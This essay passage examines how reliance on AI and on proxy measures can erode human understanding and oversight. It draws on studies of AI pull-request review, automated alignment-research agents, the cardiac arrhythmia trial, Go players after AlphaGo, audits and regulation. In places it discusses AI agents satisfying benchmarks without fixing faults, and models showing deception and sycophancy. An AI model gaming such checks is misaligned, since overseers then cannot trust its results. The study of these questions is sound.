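Programmers seem to treat AI's work with some caution. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, controlling for size. The AI-written ones received about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined received more comments on average than those by people, although all five agents' work was merged slightly sooner. In *Does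 the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), review by GitHub's Copilot was associated with a merge rate about 4% higher at any given time, but the rate was 21.5% lower for pull requests written by bots.

These differences might reflect harder tasks or worse code rather than distrust. The greater problem is that a reviewer has to know how much to distrust the work. Programmers can learn this from bugs that turn up later. In safety research, the most important errors may be ones that nobody has found, so a reviewer has little evidence to go on. General distrust also doesn't help her identify which of ten papers is wrong. It would lead her to say that she doesn't know whether the system is safe, which protects people only if the company is then willing to wait.

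AI could also make reviewers better at their job. In a proposal called debate, two AI systems argue about a claim until they reach a single disputed step that a person can judge. A reviewer who couldn't assess a whole paper might be able to assess that step. Bowkis and colleagues consider such methods among the best options, but point out that some steps will still require difficult judgements. Existing methods also lack a way to combine many results that may share a mistake, so a reviewer who judged every step correctly could still be misled by ten tests with a common flaw.

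### Two trials of automated researchers

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how well agents do research. Their results look contradictory, but they tested different kinds of task.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data for each fault, and benchmarks measured the results. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the models' other abilities. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse. However, each researcher's method was a single attempt, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they could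 have achieved with time to test and revise their ideas.

An agent that optimises a benchmark may learn to satisfy the benchmark without fixing the fault. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over, which is good evidence that the agents did more than satisfy the benchmarks they optimised. This answers part of the AI Security Institute's argument, but not the part about faults that nobody can yet measure, because the study covered faults that already had public benchmarks.

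In the same study, giving the agents ideas from human researchers as a starting point did not improve the results. A laboratory that judged research by these benchmarks would therefore have little reason to involve experienced researchers, even if they understood the subject well. In the two-equation model, that would raise r₀, the reliance that exists without a loss of understanding. The researchers might then lose understanding because they had less to do, but the study did not test this.

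In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder kind of task. They took two good papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, but not yet published. Agents received each paper's central question, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days to answer it. Each paper's authors then graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

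Two papers are a small sample, and the authors may have been hard on answers that differed from their own. But few people could have been better qualified to judge, because the authors had worked on the question themselves and could tell whether the agent had answered it. Ordinary peer reviewers, whom Kirgis and colleagues describe as overstretched and inconsistent, might have spent a few hours on each paper, and a benchmark could have shown only that the code ran.

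Neither study measured whether people who use such agents come to understand less, or whether people who understand less check the agents' work less carefully. Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers suggests that the first effect is possible, at least for people learning something new. If researchers also come to understand less, Kirgis and colleagues' method will become harder to repeat, because it needs graders who have already worked through the question themselves.

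## Where the loop has been broken or has run the other way

Reliance on proxies and machines does not always reduce understanding. Cardiologists discovered in 1989 that a measure they trusted was misleading, and professional Go players improved after machines overtook them. Both cases suggest ways to break the feedback loop.

### A trial that tested the proxy itself

Survivors of heart attacks are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the standard explanation, which is that part of the heart contracts before it has filled, and a run of these extra beats can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. By the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed extra beats and could watch the beats disappear on a portable monitor. The number of extra beats was a proxy for the risk of death, but nobody knew whether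 reducing that number saved lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first tried to suppress each patient's extra beats with encainide, flecainide or moricizine. This worked in 1,727 patients, whom they then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. So by the proxy measure, the drugs had already worked for everyone in the main part of the trial.

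After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0%). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The trial continued with moricizine, but the researchers ended this part early too, because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit looked unlikely (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

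Doctors could hardly have learned this from their own patients. A doctor who prescribed the drugs to 20 such people would have expected one or two deaths in ten months, compared with none or one without the drugs. Because the patients had all had heart attacks, an extra death would not have seemed strange, and the monitor would have suggested that the treatment was working.

The trial corrected a mistake, but there is no sign that reliance on the proxy had made doctors less knowledgeable, since they had never known whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. The proxy could also mislead doctors without anyone gaming it. Extra beats did predict sudden death, but drugs that suppressed them could still kill patients in some other way.

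Sales of this class of drugs fell by about three quarters after the results came out. But *Doctors are prescribing fewer and safer antiarrhythmic drugs than in the 1980s*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, says that doctors moved only slowly to drugs that are less risky after a heart attack. The trial didn't show how the drugs would affect other kinds of patient, but *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning to other heart diseases without relevant data. If so, some doctors replaced one rule of thumb with another that was hardly better supported by evidence.

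### Go players who improved

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go. Players could soon use superhuman programs themselves. If access to better machines always eroded skill, professional play should have declined.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used another superhuman program, KataGo, to judge each move:

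decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo estimates a 55% chance of winning after its own choice and 52% after the player's, the move scores 97%. Average move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, cites another study in which the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. A gain of that size matters because small losses add up over the 30 moves a player makes in the first 60 of a game.

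Players also left familiar sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it produces a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records. Before the superhuman programs, novel moves were about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, they were only about 0.1 points worse, because novel moves had improved by 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6.

The obvious suspicion is that players were memorising the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human play has agreed with such programs much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy their solutions. Shin and colleagues accept that some of this happens, but three of their checks indicate that copying can't explain everything:

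- About 60% of players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too.
- By the 21st move, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players gave better replies when an opponent departed from the program's line, which a memorised sequence would not have covered.

KataGo's estimate is a proxy for good play. It may underrate moves that lead to positions people find easier to handle, and overrate play that merely resembles its own. Results of games between people can't be used to check the estimate, because every game has one winner however much both players improve. Shin and colleagues also looked only at the first 60 moves, where players seem to learn most from AI, so the average gain over a whole game is probably smaller. Good moves are also only indirect evidence that players can explain why the moves are good.

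Better coaching or stronger newcomers could also explain some of the difference between players before and after 2016. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes this less likely. Go players serving in the South Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

Professional Go players have to play their matches without the machine, a constraint that most workplaces lack. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes how players use the programs to study and to review their games. A player who let a program do all her thinking at home would soon lose to one who had learned from it. Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo had made him realise he must study more, which is the opposite of the reduced effort in the model of knowledge collapse. The Go record is therefore good evidence that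 access to a better machine need not erode skill. It is much weaker evidence about jobs in which the machine does the work, since nobody there has to perform without it.

### Most people have never understood most things

Nearly everyone depends on systems they don't understand, and those systems mostly work. Jonathan Paulson made this objection in a comment on johnswentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), a blog post on whether people can outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves. He pointed out that no single person could design an iPhone or a modern airliner. People can still buy and use both because checking that work is right is often easier than doing it.

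johnswentworth replied that this is usually not why outsourcing succeeds. In most successful cases, the customer could have done the work or is buying a standard product. With standard products, other experts can tell when an expert is doing badly, even if the customer can't. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, for example, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. johnswentworth contrasts this with an uncle who hired someone to write an app for his septic business and got a slow, buggy program. As another commenter noted, nobody has to be a programmer to see that an app is slow. The uncle did see it, but he couldn't tell which programmer would have done better.

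Other experts are not always enough, though. Before 1989, a patient who asked a second cardiologist about the drugs might well have heard the same mistaken advice. A comparison of deaths protected later patients. A third commenter, DirectedEvolution, makes the related point that vaccines take great expertise to develop, but an ordinary trial can test them. In the 18th century, no king could have bought a smallpox vaccine by offering a reward, because nobody had a standard way to tell whether a treatment worked.

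Specialisation is therefore a good objection to counting every individual's ignorance as a step in the loop. The insurer's customers never knew how to value storm damage, and this did them no harm while the claims manager was reading files. The danger begins when the people everyone else relies on to check lose the ability or stop using it. This can happen even when a society loses very little knowledge in total, because only a few people may have been checking a particular thing.

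### Checking scores against outcomes

A periodic outcome check compares the proxy with the thing it stands for. It acts on the second link by the proxy route, because people can discover that a score is misleading while they still know what to replace it with. The arrhythmia trial is strong evidence that this can work, and its design shows what an adequate check needs. Among untreated patients, those with more extra beats were at greater risk, so anyone who relied on that correlation alone would have approved the drugs.

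An insurer could make the same mistake. Suppose it asks an independent assessor to value a sample of old claims, and finds that the offices with the highest quality scores settle most fairly. The score may still become misleading once handlers have a reason to raise it. To test this, the insurer could offer a bonus for higher scores in half of its offices, chosen at random, and have the assessor value new claims from every office. If the bonus raises scores but not fairness, the score is a bad target, even though it was a decent indicator before.

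Such checks take time, and people may come to harm while researchers wait for an answer. The arrhythmia trial needed well over a thousand patients, and some of them died from the treatment, but researchers could at least count deaths within a year. A check will come too late if the real outcome takes decades to appear, and it can't be done at all if the outcome is a disaster that nobody would deliberately risk.

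A random audit is cheaper. Somebody picks finished work by lot and examines it in depth, without knowing its score. Because nobody can predict which files the auditor will pick, handlers can't prepare only those. How many files she needs depends on how common the fault is:

chance of finding at least one bad file = 1 − (1 − share of bad files)^(number of files)

If 5% of settlements are unfair, an auditor who reads 50 has a 92% chance of seeing at least one unfair settlement. If 1% are unfair, her chance is only 39%, and she would have to read about 300 to raise it to 95%. Reading that many at an hour each would take two months of full-time work. This assumes that she recognises an unfair settlement whenever she reads one.

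Audits act on both routes of the second link, because the auditor tests the score and also practises her own judgement. They may also weaken the first link, because a manager who reads 50 random files each quarter can base decisions on something other than the score. But audits work only while somebody can still judge the files. An insurer that waited until nobody on its staff could value a claim would have to hire its auditors from elsewhere.

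Using several measures at once is cheaper still, and it helped in the accounting experiments, but it works only if the measures fail in different cases. A count of complaints would usefully supplement the insurer's quality score, because a customer who gets a low offer may complain even when the paperwork is tidy. But with more measures, a manager also has more chances to pick the one that makes her department look good.

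### Retraining AI more slowly

Other proposals would slow AI down. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how fast an AI system should update on people's current beliefs. People may absorb the system's answers and write them down, adding them to the next round of training data. The system would then learn from its own output as if it were fresh evidence.

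In their model, everyone starts with one independent, noisy measurement of some quantity. The best group estimate is the plain average of all the measurements, but people don't see them all. Each period, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to, until everyone agrees. If people mainly listen to their own group, the majority's measurements end up with too much weight.

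The AI system also takes a weighted average of what people believe, and feeds it back to them:

next AI output = ρ · current AI output + (1 − ρ) · weighted average of current beliefs

next belief = (1 − β) · average from the people one listens to + β · current AI output

A high ρ means slow updating, and β is how far a person relies on the AI. Suppose the majority group is twice as large as the minority, and people are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority's measurements should get 67% of the weight, but without AI they get 76%. Now add an AI system that gives the majority exactly the right 67% of its training weight. With these invented values, the model gives the following results:

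| Who relies on the AI | Majority's weight, fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Majority's weight, slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally (β = 0.5) | 70% | 68% |
| Mainly the minority (β = 0.9, against 0.05 for the majority) | 80% | 72% |

The slow system improves on 76% in both rows. The fast system makes matters worse when the minority relies on it most, because it tracks the majority's current views and transmits them to the minority, while the majority gives it little weight.

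Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this for populations whose groups are strongly segregated. If ρ is above some threshold, a range of training weights improves learning for every pattern of reliance and every degree of segregation in the range they consider, but below the threshold practically no choice of weights does. It matters that the weights work in all these cases because a developer won't know exactly who relies on the system or who listens to whom.

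The slow system works well because it preserves a record of what people believed before they influenced each other. But in the model, people measure the world only once and the world never changes, so an old record is never out of date. A medical AI that still reflected the evidence of five years ago would miss new drugs and new diseases. Because the model leaves out this main drawback of slow updating, a developer can't use it to decide how slowly to update an AI. The model also holds each person's reliance on AI fixed, so it covers only how AI can hide original information, which is part of the second link, and not whether people who know less rely on AI more.

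The model also includes an alternative to slowness, which is to use a separate AI system for each topic. If each system learns from the group with first-hand information on its topic, and that group relies on the system more than outsiders do, understanding of every topic improves compared with having no AI. Replacing these systems with a single general one worsens understanding of at least one topic. An insurer might train one system on the decisions of its storm-damage specialists and another on those of its motor specialists. It would still have to know who its specialists are, and they would have to keep forming their own opinions. There are no data yet on whether real AI systems behave as the model predicts.

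### Making AI advice less accurate

A more drastic proposal, based on the model of knowledge collapse, is for a government to make AI advice less accurate by adding noise to it, so that people still have a reason to work things out. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "garbling". It acts on the practice route of the second link.

According to MIT Stone Center's summary of the research, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the policy generally needs two stages. The government first imposes a moratorium on AI systems that give individual advice, until public knowledge has recovered past its tipping point. It then permanently caps the systems' accuracy at the level that is best in the long run. A cap alone could fail in a community already below the tipping point, because people there would still learn too little to stop the decline.

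The only support for the cap is the model, and the drawback would be immediate, because patients whose doctors used the capped system would sometimes get worse recommendations than the uncapped system could have given. Kallel and El Louadi call the remedy politically infeasible. A health minister would be unlikely to defend software deliberately made less accurate, and people could switch to an uncapped system from another country.

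A regulator would also have to know where to set the cap. In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version of the model, the best level depends on how sharply people cut their effort, how fast knowledge becomes outdated and how much public knowledge each hour of effort produces. Nobody has measured these quantities for any profession. When people barely reduce their effort, the best accuracy is at or near the highest that technology allows, so a strict cap would only do harm. For Go players, a cap on the programs would probably have prevented the improvement Shin and colleagues found.

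Kallel and El Louadi would rather improve how people pool validated knowledge, and in the original model better pooling always makes people better off. Public forums and professional networks do this, but AI may be reducing what people contribute to them. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which questions on Stack Overflow, a public site for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT came out. They caution that programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and internal documents. In that case the knowledge still exists, but outsiders can't use it, and fixing the problem would require persuading companies to publish it.

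### Practice without the machine

People can also keep their understanding by continuing to do part of the work unaided, which raises the recovery rate, *p*, and reduces the damage done by the practice route. In a January 2013 safety alert, for example, the FAA warned that pilots who constantly used automatic systems could lose some of their ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The alert was advisory and set no number of hours, so each airline had to decide how much practice was enough.

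The evidence that practice would prevent the losses is mostly indirect. The Finnish accountants regained their skill once they had to do the work again, and the Turkish pupils whose tutor withheld the answers avoided most of the harm. Neither case shows how little practice would be enough. An hour a month might preserve a skill somebody has used for 20 years but be almost useless to a beginner.

Working without AI can put other people at risk. If a clinic switched off its AI for one colonoscopy in five to keep its doctors in practice, they might miss a few growths that the AI would have pointed out. A second doctor could check the recordings afterwards, though that takes time. For low-stakes work such as reading files, the cost is mainly wages. Simulators, which pilots use, avoid the risk, but someone has to build in the kinds of failure that people will later meet.

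The practice should also match the task people still do. Someone who supervises an AI needs to recognise its mistakes, and doing ordinary cases by hand may not teach her to do that. The insurer could add some deliberately wrong drafts to the manager's queue, make sure none reached a customer, and tell her afterwards which ones she had missed. Since people adjust their trust in AI when they get quick feedback, this could also affect the first link.

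### Writing down why one understands

In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) proposes that engineers treat understanding as something they have to justify. Before a company puts a critical system into service, its engineers often write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Bloomfield worries that automation makes these documents faster to produce while fewer people understand them. He cites the illusion of explanatory depth, a bias in which people think they understand a complicated system until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

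He suggests two documents. An Understanding Basis would set out the argument that the available understanding is enough for a particular decision, such as whether to deploy a system, and list the assumptions and simplified models that judgement depends on. In a Personal Understanding Statement, each person involved would explain what they understand, what they still doubt and why they understand enough for their role. The process would include "designed friction", deliberate pauses and questions that stop reviewers from simply accepting what a program has generated.

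This remedy mainly concerns people who don't realise how little they understand. A manager who has to explain how the quality score works to someone who can ask questions may find that she can't. If the rules allow her to sign anyway, she might rely on the score even more, because she now knows that her own judgement is poor. The remedy weakens the loop only if the decision has to wait until somebody can explain the system.

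Bloomfield describes the work as preliminary and has not yet tested it. Adopting it would take senior people's time and delay some useful systems. He also recognises that automation might produce "persuasive paperwork" at industrial scale. This could happen to his own two documents, because an AI system can write a fluent statement of personal understanding for someone who has none.

### When the remedy becomes another score

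Any evidence an organisation collects about understanding can become a proxy for it. If an airline counts hours of manual flying, its pilots could log them on calm days over familiar routes. An auditor whose bonus depends on the number of files she reads will read quickly. American bank regulators likewise replaced credit ratings with another proxy.

Adding another check may not help. If a second program scores the managers' statements, managers will learn what scores well. In Christiano's story, people audited the auditors and still ended up unable to tell what a factory made. Eventually a person has to look at the work itself or at an outcome that is hard to fake, such as deaths in the arrhythmia trial.

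Bloomfield's suggestions for testing reviewers are more promising than the documents, because a reviewer can't pass by producing text. One is to show reviewers plausible but logically flawed automated arguments and see whether they notice the flaws. Another is to take away the automated assistance and ask them to defend the reasoning. Both tests would be harder to game if the examiner changed the questions each time and didn't attach a large bonus to the result. They could still fail eventually, for example if a company planted the same three errors every year and its reviewers learned to find those.

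The accounting experiments suggest another safeguard: involving people in choosing the goal. A manager who helped decide that the insurer should treat customers fairly is less likely to forget that fair treatment is the purpose of the audit.

### Why one firm may not slow down alone

Most of these remedies cost money now and prevent harm later, often to somebody else. Suppose two insurers each have costs of €500 a policy, and one spends another €15 on audits and training. Customers can't see how fairly an insurer settles claims until they make a claim, so many will buy the cheaper policy. If the careful insurer loses business, it may cut the audits, even though its managers know the score is misleading. The loop's first link plays no part in this, because competition can keep a firm relying on a score even when the firm understands what it is losing.

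Catalini and colleagues point out that competitors can also hire the people a firm has trained. An accuracy cap would be even harder for a firm to adopt alone, since users would have good reason to leave a deliberately weakened system. Johnswentworth advises people to improve their own understanding before they outsource a problem to AI, but a company that followed this advice would have to be patient too, when its rivals might not wait.

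Drug makers faced similar incentives. A company that sells a drug to suppress extra heartbeats gains little from a trial that might show the drug kills people. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's argument that the companies' financial interests heavily biased the evidence about these drugs. The US government helped to pay for the trial that exposed the harm. An outside body can pay for checks that no competitor would carry out, and a rule that applies to every firm removes the advantage of skipping them. But firms will try to meet such a rule as cheaply as possible, so it needs inspectors who can tell whether the checks were done or only logged. The FAA approved an aircraft with missing bolts even when it issued the certificates itself.

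Competition can increase people's understanding as well as reduce it. Professional Go players respond to intense competition by studying harder, because their results depend on what they can do without help. The insurers, by contrast, compete on price and on results that customers can see before they buy. If a regulator published how often random audits found each insurer's settlements unfair, the insurer that had kept people who could judge a claim would benefit from having them.
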